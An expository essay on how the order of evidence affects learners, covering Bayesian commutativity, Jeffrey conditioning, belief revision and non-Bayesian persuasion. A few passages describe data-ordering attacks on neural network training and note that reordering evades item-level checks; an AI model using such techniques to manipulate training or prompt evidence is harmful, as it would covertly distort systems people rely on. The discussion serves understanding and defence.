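# Manipulating learners through the order in which they receive evidence

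## What does it mean for a learner to depend on the order of evidence?

An order effect occurs when a learner reaches different conclusions from the same evidence only because it arrived in a different order. Thomas Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, describes an extreme imaginary case. A man with no opinion about a hypothesis consults two equally reliable authorities, one of whom testifies that it is true and the other that it is false. The man is a dogmatist, meaning that once he believes something, he dismisses all later evidence against it as misleading. He therefore ends up agreeing with whichever authority he hears first, even though he hears the same two testimonies in either order. He may have chosen whom to visit first only because that authority's office was closer to his home.

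Whoever arranges this man's appointments can therefore choose his opinion without telling him anything false or withholding anything. Real learners are less extreme, but whoever controls the order of evidence can also influence people, neural networks during training, and language models that read evidence in a prompt, though to very different degrees.

The dogmatist is right that if a hypothesis is true, any evidence against it is misleading, and ignoring misleading evidence sounds like good policy. Kelly's answer, which he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, is that the first testimony justified the man's belief only as long as it was all he had. Once the second testimony arrives, he may no longer have good reason for the belief, and then he has no good reason to dismiss the testimony either. His mistake is to use a conclusion drawn from half of the evidence to dismiss the other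 half. Kelly assumes the Commutativity of Evidence Principle, which many philosophers treat as a test for any theory of rational belief. According to this principle, insofar as reasonable belief depends on a person's total evidence, the order in which that evidence came in makes no difference. Kelly adds that the principle needs considerable refinement before it fits particular cases.

A learner is order-invariant if it reaches the same final result for every ordering of the same evidence. Two order effects are common. In a primacy effect, early items influence the final judgment more than late ones. Kelly's dogmatist is the extreme case, since his first item has all the influence. In a recency effect, late items have more influence, as with someone who always agrees with the last person to speak. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* (Rottman and Zhang, 2025) connects these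 patterns to what a learner stores. Someone who keeps only tallies of how often a medicine worked and how often it failed can show neither effect, because tallies don't record when anything happened. Someone who keeps a single running estimate and adjusts it slightly after each experience will tend to show a recency effect.

Sometimes the order of evidence is itself informative, and then a learner ought to respond to it. Rottman and Zhang point out that favoring recent experience makes sense in a changing world, where last week predicts tomorrow better than last year does. Jacobs (2025), in *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision*, gives an everyday example in which "Alice is sick" followed by "Bob visits Alice" suggests that Bob is kind, while the reverse order may suggest that Bob made her ill. A listener who assumes that the sentences follow the order of events is relying on a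 real convention of storytelling. We can separate such cases from order effects by treating the date of an event as part of the evidence. If the learner still reaches a different conclusion when the same dated items arrive in another sequence, the sequence alone is responsible.

### Bayes' rule as a yardstick

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows what order-invariance looks like in practice. Its simplest form for this purpose uses odds. The odds of a hypothesis H are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence E is the probability of E if H is true, divided by the probability of E if H is false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

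P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

Suppose a hypothesis starts at odds of 1:1, a probability of 50 percent, and there are two independent items of evidence. Item A has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it favors the hypothesis. Item B has a likelihood ratio of 1/2, so it counts against the hypothesis. A learner who receives A first moves from 1:1 to 4:1 (80 percent) and then, after B, to 2:1 (67 percent). A learner who receives B first moves from 1:1 to 1:2 (33 percent) and then, after A, to 2:1. The learners are far apart after one item but agree after both, because multiplying the odds by 4 and then by 1/2 gives the same result as multiplying them in the opposite order.

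One might suspect that this works only because the items are independent. It holds in general, provided that the learner evaluates each new item in the light of those already received. Suppose that two newspapers print the same agency report, and that the report on its own has a likelihood ratio of 4. The first newspaper multiplies the odds by 4. The second adds nothing, so its likelihood ratio, given the first, is 1. If the reader picks up the newspapers in the other order, the credit goes to the other newspaper and the product is still 4. The same bookkeeping works for partial overlap, since the probability of both items can be split up in two ways:

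P(A and B | H) = P(A | H) × P(B | H and A) = P(B | H) × P(A | H and B)

Jacobs proves the result for updating on any two pieces of evidence, without assuming they are independent. In one of his examples, a friend has three children aged 4 and 5, two of them twins. Counting only sex and age, there are 12 possible families. A visitor hears a girl's voice behind the door, and then a four-year-old boy opens it. These observations are not independent, because seeing the boy lowers the probability that there is at least one girl from 7/8 to 4/5. But each observation only rules out the families that do not fit it. The voice leaves 10 of the 12, and the boy then leaves 5. If the boy appears first, he leaves 7, and the voice then leaves the same 5. Order also makes no difference with less decisive evidence, where each update multiplies the probability of each possibility by a weight and rescales the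 total to one.

Some machine learners are also unaffected by the order of evidence. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a curve and its uncertainty from scattered measurements, reaches the same final state from a given set of measurements in any order. This makes it a useful comparison for language models in *Elicitation Matters* (2026). Other updating rules, including some respectable ones, do depend on order. Researchers who study human judgment often call the Bayesian insensitivity to order "path independence", and *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) treats order effects in people as departures from it.

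Order-invariance is a weaker property than correctness, because a learner can reach the same wrong answer in every order. A reader who mistakes the two newspapers for independent sources will reach odds of 16:1 where 4:1 is correct, whichever newspaper comes first. That reader is open to other kinds of manipulation, but nobody can exploit the mistake by rearranging the newspapers.

### Three kinds of learner

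For a person, evidence means testimony, documents, exhibits and experience, and the conclusion is a judgment such as a verdict, a diagnosis or a stated probability. The evidence arrives over time, and a person who has heard the first witness cannot hear the second as if they had not heard the first.

A neural network needs more explanation. It is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label. Its evidence is the set of training examples. The usual way to fit the parameters to them is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes many small corrections, each computed from a small group of examples. That group is a batch. For each batch, the computer measures the network's error, works out the direction in which a change of parameters would increase that error fastest (the gradient),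 and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient of the error on this batch

The learning rate sets the size of the step. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and training usually takes many epochs. With 50,000 examples and batches of 100, one epoch consists of 500 corrections. Each correction starts from the parameters that the previous one produced, so the order of the examples can affect the result.

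Trainers normally shuffle the examples, and many draw a new random order for every epoch, a practice known as random reshuffling. A computer typically calculates this "random" order from a starting number called the seed, so the same seed and software produce the same order again. Shuffling matters to the theory of SGD because a batch picked at random gives, on average, the same gradient as the full training set, although any single batch may be far from that average. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) observe in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* that practitioners rarely test or enforce this randomness.

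A network's "conclusion" can mean its final parameters, which are almost never identical for two different orders of evidence. More often it means the trained network's behavior, that is, which outputs it gives for new inputs. Behavior is what matters to anyone who uses the network, and two networks can give nearly the same answers even when their parameters differ in every digit.

A language model is also a neural network, so the order of its training data may affect it in the way just described. When in use, it can also receive evidence in its prompt, the text that a user supplies. Reading a prompt ordinarily doesn't change the model's parameters. Here the evidence is a series of passages, such as summaries of six clinical trials, the order is their position in the text, and the conclusion is the answer or probability that the model then states. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling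 Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures such stated beliefs in decibans, a logarithmic scale on which multiplying the odds by ten adds ten points. In the worked example above, item A adds about 6 decibans and item B subtracts about 3, so the total is about 3 in either order.

### Ordering, selecting and fabricating

An order-only manipulator is someone who can choose the sequence of evidence but cannot add, remove, repeat or alter any item. The restriction is severe, and most real persuaders do not observe it. A lawyer decides which witnesses to call as well as when to call them. The difference shows up clearly if the learner from the worked example, who starts at 1:1 and updates by Bayes' rule, takes every item at face value:

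| What the manipulator does | Final odds | What a check of the items would find |
|---|---|---|
| Reorders A and B | 2:1 | Both items present, once each, unaltered |
| Withholds B | 4:1 | A missing item |
| Presents A twice, as if it were two independent items | 8:1 | A duplicate |
| Adds a forged item with a likelihood ratio of 10 | 20:1 | An item with no genuine source |

Bayes' rule protects this learner against reordering but not against the other moves. Attacks on training can be divided in the same way. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish changing the order of whole batches, moving individual examples between batches, and replacing examples so that some repeat and others never appear. Replacement is a form of selection, even when every example is genuine.

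Timing can blur the boundary between reordering evidence and withholding it. If the learner in the example has to decide after one item, whoever controls the order determines whether it decides at 4:1 or at 1:2, and in effect withholds the other item. The same happens when a juror stops listening, when a trainer halts partway through an epoch, or when software cuts off the end of a long prompt. An effect is purely due to order only if the learner receives all the evidence before reaching the conclusion being evaluated.

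Some familiar examples do not fully meet that standard. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Evidence Order Bias* that a rational judge should not care which party presents its case first. He extends the point to children who learn that their own country was in the right in its wars, later find out that foreign children learn the same about theirs, and still favor the country they heard about first. Unlike the judge's case, the schooling example does not isolate the effect of order, because pupils study one side for years and get only a brief summary of the other. Hanson replies that a summary carries most of the relevant information. A reader commenting on the post objects that a person who has not examined the other side's evidence cannot tell whether it deserves equal weight. The objection seems right about order, since the two groups of pupils never hold the same evidence.

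Hanson also concedes that small random influences will always leave some trace of order in a person's beliefs. He thinks it is enough for rationality that beliefs not depend on order in substantial and predictable ways. A manipulator needs the dependence to be both substantial and predictable. Two training runs with different seeds almost always yield slightly different networks, but this does not help a manipulator who cannot predict which order will push the network in the desired direction.

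Even where the effect of order is predictable, its manipulation is hard to detect, because checks on evidence mostly look at the items: whether a document is authentic, whether a label is correct, whether anything is missing or appears twice. Such checks examine what mathematicians call a multiset, which Jacobs explains as a collection that records how many times each item occurs and ignores their order. A manipulator who changes only the order leaves the multiset unchanged, so inspecting it cannot reveal the interference. Shumailov and colleagues similarly argue that an attacker who uses the whole training set, never oversamples an example and adds no noise leaves little for simple countermeasures to detect.

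It can be hard to tell from an order alone whether someone chose it to manipulate the learner. Evidence has to arrive in some order, and there is often no neutral one to compare it with. Ten items can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, all equally likely under random shuffling. A sequence sorted from most to least favorable would arouse suspicion, but a manipulator with millions of alternatives may find one that works and has no obvious pattern. The most direct test is to give the learner the same items in another order and see whether the conclusion changes. This can take seconds for a language model reading a prompt. Testing the order of a neural network's training data requires training the network again, and a person who has already heard the evidence can't be retested as if they hadn't.

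## Which rules for updating beliefs give the same answer in every order?

Bayes' rule is order-invariant, but in its usual form it requires the learner to become certain of each item of evidence. Real evidence is often vaguer. A hiker who glimpses a cloud through the trees may come away thinking that it is probably a storm cloud, without being able to name anything that the glimpse made certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, known as Jeffrey conditioning. The learner first settles on a new probability for the uncertain proposition E, and then works out the new probability of any other proposition A:

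new P(A) = new P(E) × old P(A | E) + new P(not-E) × old P(A | not-E)

The right side uses the old conditional probabilities because the rule applies only when the experience doesn't change them, a condition called rigidity. The glimpse changes the hiker's opinion of this cloud, but not of how often storm clouds bring rain. Suppose the hiker gives rain a probability of 0.9 if E is true (the cloud is a storm cloud) and 0.2 if E is false. When P(E) is 0.5, the probability of rain is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If the glimpse raises P(E) to 0.8, the probability of rain rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

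Now the light changes, and another glimpse sets P(E) to 0.3. The probability of rain drops to 41 percent, exactly as if the 0.8 glimpse had never happened. The hiker would finish at 76 percent if the glimpses came in the opposite order. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) describes a similar case, in which the later item "overwrites" the earlier one. This is the most extreme recency effect possible, and it comes from a rule that many philosophers regard as a natural extension of Bayes' rule.

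Order can matter even when the inputs don't contradict each other. Carl Wagner, a mathematician, works through an example of Jeffrey's in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*. It is like drawing a ticket from a hat that holds ten: one numbered 1, two numbered 2, three numbered 3 and four numbered 4. The chance that the ticket is low (1 or 2) is 30 percent, and the chance that it is an end number (1 or 4) is 50 percent. The learner then gets two dim glimpses of the ticket. One sets the probability of "low" to 50 percent, and the other sets the probability of "end number" to 50 percent. If the glimpse about "low" comes first, it also lowers "end number" to 45.2 percent. The second glimpse then restores "end number" to 50 percent but lowers "low" to 48.9 percent. In the reverse order, the glimpse about "end number" changes nothing, because that probability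 is already 50 percent, and the learner finishes with "low" at 50 percent and "end number" at 45.2 percent.

Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 that two such revisions give the same result in both orders only if neither changes the probabilities that the other sets. The ticket example doesn't meet this condition, because revising the probability of "low" also changes the probability of "end number".

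### Measuring what an experience adds

Wagner recounts that Rudolf Carnap had already identified the source of the trouble in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. The probability that a learner reports after an experience reflects everything the learner knows, including what came before, so it doesn't measure what the new experience contributed. Dividing the new odds by the old odds isolates that contribution. This ratio is the Bayes factor, and it equals the likelihood ratio when the learner becomes certain of the evidence.

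For the hiker, moving from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the odds on a storm cloud by 4. Moving from 0.8 to 0.3 then takes the odds from 4:1 to 3:7, a Bayes factor of 3/28. If the 0.3 glimpse had come first, it would have taken the odds from 1:1 to 3:7, a factor of 3/7. So a glimpse that sets P(E) to 0.3 is much stronger evidence against a storm cloud when it comes second than when it comes first. If we instead fix the factors at 4 and 3/7, the hiker ends at odds of 12:7 (63 percent) in either order.

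Hartry Field showed in 1978 that this works in general. He rewrote Jeffrey's formula to take averages of Bayes factors as inputs, and the new formula directly implies that equal inputs give equal results in either order. Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, simplified the treatment and argued that the worry about order came from misdescribing "the same learning". Equal Bayes factors are enough to make the order irrelevant, and they are also necessary if any two answers to one question are both compatible with some answer to the other.

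In the ticket example, the glimpse about "low" has a Bayes factor of 7/3, and the glimpse about "end number" has a Bayes factor of 23/19 when it comes second. Applying these factors in either order leaves "low" at 48.9 percent and "end number" at 50 percent. It matters that the factors are ratios of odds. Jeffrey first tried ratios of probabilities, and when he reversed the order, he got intermediate probabilities that added up to 441/437, slightly more than one.

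### Is the order dependence a defect?

Frank Döring and other philosophers have counted the order dependence against Jeffrey's rule. In the best-known reply, *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?* (2000), Marc Lange argues that reversing the sequence of probabilities does not reverse the sequence of experiences. The hiker must get a much clearer view of a storm cloud to go from 0.3 to 0.8 than to go from 0.5 to 0.8. The two orders therefore involve different experiences, so it is not surprising that they lead to different final probabilities.

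Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, accepts the observation but thinks it reveals a different fault in Jeffrey's rule. In ordinary Bayesian updating, the input is the thing learned. If Lange is right, the inputs to Jeffrey's rule are of another kind, and Cassell argues that this difference makes them defective. On her view, the framework is either order-dependent or order-invariant for the wrong kind of input.

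Bayes factors look like the right kind, but they are difficult to interpret. Field treated his numbers as the direct effect of a sensory stimulus. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that repeating the stimulus would then drive the learner toward certainty. If one look at the cloud multiplies the odds by 4, five identical looks would multiply them by 1,024, although the later looks add almost nothing. Wagner keeps Field's mathematics but takes the factor to represent what the learner learns, so a look that teaches nothing has a factor of 1. The factor then can't be determined from the experience alone. In an example from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, the Bayes factor for an update is 8, 1 or about 0.44, depending on what the observer believed beforehand.

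Wagner seems right about the mathematics, but his result protects only learners who respond to each piece of evidence by multiplying their odds by a fixed factor. Suppose a juror leaves every confident witness "about 80 percent sure" of that witness's story, whatever the juror thought beforehand. The same testimony then produces the same probability whether it is heard first or last, so Lange's defense doesn't apply. Because the last witness determines what this juror ends up believing, whoever schedules the witnesses can gain an advantage by putting the favorable one last.

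The appropriate response depends on what the message means. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) suggests that Jeffrey's rule suits corrections, while a rule due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which takes likelihoods as its input, suits improvements. A learner's beliefs stay the same under Pearl's rule when it receives no information, and under Jeffrey's rule when it is told what it already believes. A revised forecast from the same weather office is a correction and should replace the old one. A forecast from an independent office is an improvement, and the hiker should combine it with the first. Pearl's rule does this and gives the same result in either order.

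### Biased rules that ignore order

Order-invariance doesn't require Bayes' rule either. In *Divisible Updating* (2019), the economist Martin Cripps calls an updating rule divisible if it gives the same final belief however the learner splits up the evidence. A learner using such a rule can update once on two items together, or on one and then on the other in light of the first, and reach the same belief. Cripps shows that divisibility is equivalent to order-invariance as long as the names of the signals make no difference.

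He adds two further conditions. Evidence that is equally probable under every hypothesis must leave beliefs unchanged, and there must be a starting point from which suitable evidence can lead to any belief, with each belief corresponding to just one strength of evidence. The rules that satisfy all of this are exactly those of the form

new belief = F⁻¹(Bayes' rule applied to F(old belief))

where F is a fixed one-to-one map from beliefs to beliefs. The learner converts its belief into what Cripps calls a shadow belief, updates that by Bayes' rule, and converts the result back. It is easy to see why order drops out. Converting back after one item and converting again before the next cancel each other, so a long series of updates amounts to one conversion, a string of ordinary Bayesian updates, and one conversion back. The harder part of the proof is that no other rule will do. For this Cripps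 takes logarithms of the ratios between probabilities, which turns the condition into an equation that mathematicians solved in the 1950s.

One such rule, geometric weighting, uses a map F that raises the odds to a power a. Working through the three steps gives

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^(1/a)

If a is less than 1, the learner overreacts to evidence, and if a is greater than 1, it underreacts. Take a = 1/2 and the earlier example, in which the odds start at 1:1 and items A and B have likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/2. The shadow odds are the square root of the actual odds, so they also start at 1:1. If A comes first, the shadow odds go to 4:1, which means actual odds of 16:1. Item B then halves the shadow odds to 2:1, which means actual odds of 4:1. If B comes first, the shadow odds go to 1:2 and the actual odds to 1:4. Item A then brings the shadow odds to 2:1 and the actual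 odds to 4:1. The learner's odds change more at each step than those of a Bayesian, who would end at 2:1, but they end at the same value in both orders.

Cripps contrasts this with a rule that looks just as reasonable. The learner calculates the probability given by Bayes' rule and moves only part of the way to it, say halfway. The table shows the final probability for a learner who starts at 50 percent.

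| Rule | A, then B | B, then A | Both in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Geometric weighting, a = 1/2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Geometric weighting, a = 2 | 58.6% | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| Halfway to the Bayesian answer | 56.6% | 57.9% | 58.3% |

The cautious learner in the last row reaches three different answers from the same evidence. It can also change its belief in response to worthless evidence if it takes that evidence in pieces, even when it intends to ignore it. Cripps describes two signals that point in opposite directions with equal strength, so the pair is equally probable under both hypotheses. With likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4, the halfway learner goes from 50 percent to 48.4 percent if the unfavorable signal comes last, and to 51.6 percent if the favorable one does.

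Some divisible rules are ones that nobody would recommend. A learner who swaps the two hypotheses, and so becomes more confident of whichever one the evidence counts against, is order-invariant. So is a dogmatist who never changes an opinion, although that learner fails the condition that evidence can lead to any belief. Kelly's dogmatist is different because he starts out open to persuasion. If F is continuous and the learner draws the right conclusion from decisive evidence, the learner's beliefs converge on the truth as independent evidence accumulates, provided the evidence can distinguish the hypotheses. With more than two hypotheses, Bayes' rule is the only rule left if we also require the old belief always to be a weighted average of the possible new ones.

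Order-independence is equivalent to divisibility only if it must also hold for evidence whose parts overlap. Many more rules give the same answer in every order when the items are independent and arrive one at a time. For example, a learner who caps each item's likelihood ratio at 3 might multiply the odds by 3 for item A and by 1/2 for item B, whichever comes first. But two overlapping reports might have likelihood ratios of 4 and then 1 in one order, and 2 and then 2 in the other. Starting from even odds, a Bayesian reaches 4:1 in both orders, while the capped learner reaches 3:1 in the first and 4:1 in the second.

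### Logical belief revision

Many systems that reason with evidence hold a set of sentences as true, rather than assigning probabilities, and revise the set when a new sentence arrives. The standard theory of such revision is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Its central requirements are that the learner accepts the new sentence, stays consistent where possible, and gives up no more beliefs than necessary. Accepting every new sentence is enough to make order matter. A learner who hears "the bridge is open" and then "the bridge is closed" ends up believing that it is closed, while one who hears them in the reverse order ends up believing that it is open.

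AGM deals with single revisions and places few constraints on a series of them. Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, showed that AGM permits improper responses to sequences of observations, and added four postulates. *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update* (2023) sets them out. One says that if the later sentence alone would lead the learner to believe the earlier one, the learner must also believe the earlier one after hearing both in order. Another says the same about not rejecting the earlier sentence. The other two require the learner to end up with the same beliefs as if only the later sentence had arrived. One of these applies when the later sentence implies the earlier one, and the other, C2, applies when the later sentence contradicts it.

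C2 can make a learner drop more beliefs than the contradiction requires. Suppose a traveler with no opinion about a train hears "it is on time and leaves from platform 4", and then "it does not leave from platform 4". C2 then requires the traveler to believe only what the second announcement alone would have supported, so the traveler stops believing that the train is on time, although nobody has denied it. If the announcements come in the reverse order, the traveler ends up believing that the train is on time and leaves from platform 4.

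Learners who receive the same evidence in different orders can also agree at first but disagree after learning something new. In the usual models, a learner ranks all possible situations by plausibility and believes whatever holds in the top-ranked ones. Suppose two tourists start with no opinions and hear that a museum is open and that it is free, but in opposite orders. Both believe both claims. Then they learn that the museum is not both open and free. Under a method called lexicographic revision, every situation that fits a new sentence moves above every situation that doesn't, so each tourist keeps the claim they heard later. Under natural revision, only the most plausible situations that fit the new sentence move to the top, so each tourist keeps the claim they heard earlier. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011) identifies these methods as the opposite extremes of what Darwiche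 and Pearl allow, with natural revision making as few changes as possible.

Later information gets priority by design. According to *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, most schemes for repeated revision rest on some version of the argument that the most recent information is best. *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (2014) uses recency as its default measure of reliability and discards an earlier observation if a more recent one contradicts it. This suits a robot whose sensors report on a changing room much better than it suits a reader of documents about a fixed past event. Somebody may choose the order in which those documents arrive. Ranking reports by the date of the observation, or by a reliability that doesn't depend on when they arrive, would remove this opportunity for manipulation, but the learner would have to keep the reports or at least their rankings.

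Some theories fall between logic and full probability. *Pseudo-Bayesian updating* (Zhao, 2022) studies learners who assign probabilities but receive only statements such as "rain is at least as likely as sunshine". Its axioms require that order not matter when statements neither reinforce nor contradict each other, and that learners leave their beliefs unchanged when they receive a statement they already believe. These learners are prone to a recency effect, though repeating the same statements may reduce it.

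### What a learner must remember

Any learner can become order-invariant by storing all the evidence and judging it all together. The halfway learner in the table would then answer 58.3 percent whatever the order. The learner doesn't need to store the order, so Jacobs recommends keeping data as a multiset.

Often a much smaller record is enough. A sufficient statistic is a summary that works as well as the full data for comparing the hypotheses under consideration. If a coin's tosses are independent, the numbers of heads and tails are enough to judge whether it is biased. A learner can update these two counts after each toss and forget the sequence. For measurements that follow a normal distribution (the standard bell curve) with unknown center and width, the number of measurements, their sum and the sum of their squares are sufficient. But for some distributions, such as the Cauchy distribution,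 which is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails, the learner has to keep every measurement, though not the order in which they arrived.

Cripps (2018), in an earlier version of *Divisible Updating*, points out that a divisible learner needs to remember nothing about the past except its current beliefs. Without divisibility, the final belief also depends on how often and when the learner updated. Suppose one person has stood at a bus stop and grown a little more pessimistic each minute, while another has just arrived and learned that no bus has come. The two may disagree even if they started with the same beliefs and use the same rule. A learner whose rule is not divisible has to weigh the effort of remembering the evidence against the effort of processing it repeatedly.

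However, "current beliefs" has to mean more than a single number. A newspaper reader who remembers only "80 percent likely", and not which agency report led to that figure, cannot tell whether the next article adds anything to that report. A list of probabilities is also not enough, because it covers only the hypotheses the learner had in mind. If a detective thinks of a new suspect halfway through a case, the old probabilities do not show how well the earlier clues fit that suspect. The detective has to go back to those clues, or the new suspect will be judged only on the ones that came later.

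Limited memory can create an order effect even in a simple task. Suppose a learner counts witnesses for and against a claim but can store only three states: for, neutral and against. It starts at neutral, and each witness moves it one step, except that a further witness on the side it already favors has no effect. Two witnesses support the claim and one opposes it. If the opposing witness speaks last, the learner ends at neutral, because the second supporting witness had no effect. If the opposing witness speaks first, the learner moves to "against", then to neutral, and ends at "for". An exact running count for n witnesses needs 2n + 1 states. A learner that records only whether any counterexample has appeared needs just two states and reaches the same answer in every order, but it cannot tell one counterexample from fifty.

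## How far can the choice of order push a learner that does not update by Bayes' rule?

An example is a learner whose belief is a number between 0 and 1 and whose evidence is a series of zeros and ones. After each item, it moves its belief a fixed fraction of the way toward that item. With a fraction of 0.2 and a starting belief of 0.5, a one moves the belief to 0.6 and a zero moves it to 0.4. If the learner sees five zeros followed by five ones, starting from 0.5, its belief falls to 0.16 and then rises to 0.73. In the reverse order, its belief rises to 0.84 and then falls to 0.27. A learner that took the plain average of the ten items would reach 0.5 whatever the order.

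If k is the fraction, the rule is

new belief = (1 − k) × old belief + k × item

Each later update multiplies an item's contribution by 1 − k, so after n items, item number i has the weight

k × (1 − k)^(n − i)

and the starting belief keeps a weight of (1 − k)^n. In the example, the last item has a weight of 0.2 and the first a weight of 0.027, which makes a strong recency effect. An order-only manipulator gets the highest final belief by putting all the ones at the end and the lowest by putting them all at the beginning. With m ones and n − m zeros, the distance between these two results is

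[1 − (1 − k)^m] × [1 − (1 − k)^(n − m)]

This distance is 0.45 in the example. With fifty zeros and fifty ones it is almost 1, so the manipulator can bring the learner close to certainty in either direction. The manipulator does not need balanced evidence: five ones after ninety-five zeros leave the belief at 0.67. A smaller fraction reduces the effect of order only when there are few items. With k = 0.02, the distance for ten items is under 0.01, but the learner has barely moved from its starting belief, and with five hundred items of each kind the distance is almost 1 again. The learner can remove the effect of order by counting its items and moving 1/2 of the way at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on, which produces the plain average.

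The halfway learner described earlier is similar, but it moves toward the Bayesian answer rather than toward the item itself. Economists call it a conservative Bayesian, and *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) also uses it to compare two opposite signals in both orders. Swapping one such pair has a tiny effect, but the effects accumulate. If each signal is right 75 percent of the time and the learner starts at 50 percent, five signals of one kind followed by five of the other take it to 64 or 36 percent, depending on which kind comes last.

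Sorting items by how favorable they are may not be the best strategy if one item changes the effect of another. *A Calculus of Discernment* (2026) models a customer with fading memory who receives four marketing messages, one of which makes the customer more receptive to messages about how well the product works. The customer's final belief ranges from 0.130 to 0.256 across the 24 possible orders. The best order delays the preparatory message until just before the decisive one. The model's parameters were chosen for illustration and do not come from customer data.

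### Misreading contrary evidence

Other learners give too much weight to what they hear first. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models an agent deciding between two hypotheses that start out equally likely. The agent receives a series of independent signals, each of which points to the true hypothesis with the same probability, above one half. When the agent leans toward one hypothesis and a signal supports the other, it misreads the signal, with probability q, as support for the hypothesis it already favors. It reads all other signals correctly. The agent doesn't know that it misreads signals, and otherwise applies Bayes' rule. If q is 1, the agent always favors whichever hypothesis the first signal supported.

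A short example shows how much the first signal matters. Suppose that signals are right 75 percent of the time, so each shifts the odds by a factor of 3, and that q is 1/2. The agent receives one signal for A and two for B. If the signal for A comes first, the agent moves to odds of 3:1 on A. Half the time it then misreads the first signal for B and moves to 9:1 on A. It ends at 27:1 if it also misreads the last signal and at 3:1 if it does not. The other half of the time it reads the first signal for B correctly and returns to even odds. Because it is then undecided, it also reads the last signal correctly and ends at 3:1 on B.

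| Order of signals | Chance that the agent ends up favoring A | Average final probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, B | 50% | 55% |
| B, A, B | 0% | 14% |
| B, B, A | 0% | 14% |
| Any order, Bayes' rule without misreading | 0% | 25% |

More contrary evidence may not reverse the effect of early signals. If q is 3/4, an agent who hears one signal for A and then an endless run of signals for B still has a two-in-three chance of favoring A forever.

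Rabin and Schrag's own results concern signals that arrive by chance. They prove that the agent is on average overconfident in whichever hypothesis it favors. They also find that, with unlimited evidence, the agent becomes certain of the false hypothesis with positive probability if q exceeds 1 − 1/(2θ), where θ is the probability that a signal is right. For θ = 0.75 the threshold is 1/3, and with q = 1/2 about 13 percent of agents become certain of the false hypothesis. Below the threshold, every agent eventually finds the truth. Even above it, the agent's favored hypothesis is more often true than false when nobody chooses the order of the signals.

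A manipulator who wants this learner to believe A should present the items that favor A first, whereas with the fixed-fraction learner those items should come last. A manipulator who mistakes one kind of learner for the other will push it away from A.

### Making the best of a small memory

Neither of these learners uses its evidence well, but Wilson (2003) shows in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* that order effects can also arise in an agent that does as well as its memory permits. The agent has a fixed number of memory states and must choose between two equally likely hypotheses. After each signal there is a small, constant probability that the evidence stops and the agent has to decide. When the agent expects a long series, the best rule is to start in the middle state and move one state up or down with each signal. Once the agent reaches the top or bottom state,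 it ignores contrary signals almost every time.

The agent ignores almost all contrary signals in the end states because it knows least in the middle states and does not want to be there when it has to decide. But if it never left the end states, a few early signals would determine its decision. Suppose there are three memory states and signals are right 75 percent of the time. An agent that never leaves an end state will be right 75 percent of the time. In a long series, one that responds to every contrary signal, like the three-state witness counter described earlier, will be right about 81 percent of the time, and one that rarely leaves the end states will be right nearly 90 percent of the time.

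Wilson then compares sequences that begin with a run of favorable signals with sequences that end with one. In short sequences the run has more influence at the beginning, because the agent reaches an end state and stays there, but in sufficiently long ones it has more influence at the end, because the agent has had time to leave the state that an early run put it in. A manipulator therefore needs to know how long the sequence is relative to how often the agent changes its mind. The rule is optimal only for signals that arrive independently, and Wilson doesn't claim that it is the best defense against someone who arranges them. In an experiment on how clients judge financial advisers, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues found some evidence that people behave as limited-memory models predict.

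### Persuasion by disclosure and persuasion by order

Economists have written extensively about persuasion, but mostly about what a sender discloses rather than the order. In the standard model, from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2009), the sender designs an investigation and a Bayesian receiver sees the result. The usual example is a prosecutor facing a judge who thinks the defendant is guilty with probability 30 percent and will convict if that probability reaches 50 percent. The prosecutor can choose a test that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. An incriminating result then raises the probability of guilt to 50 percent, and the judge convicts in 60 percent of cases. The judge sees only one result, so the prosecutor has no order to choose.

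de Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, extend the model to receivers whose final belief is a fixed distortion of the Bayesian one. Such receivers are not always easier to persuade. A judge who moves only halfway to the Bayesian answer convicts in at most 43 percent of cases. de Clippel and Zhang prove that no two rules in a broad class, Bayes' rule included, can be ranked in the sender's favor across all persuasion problems. They treat a single disclosure, so this too is a result about content. Rabin and Schrag's agent falls outside their method, because the same contrary signal can leave it with either of two beliefs. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) adds that persuasion does not make a receiver with a linear bias worse off, again with reference to what the sender reveals.

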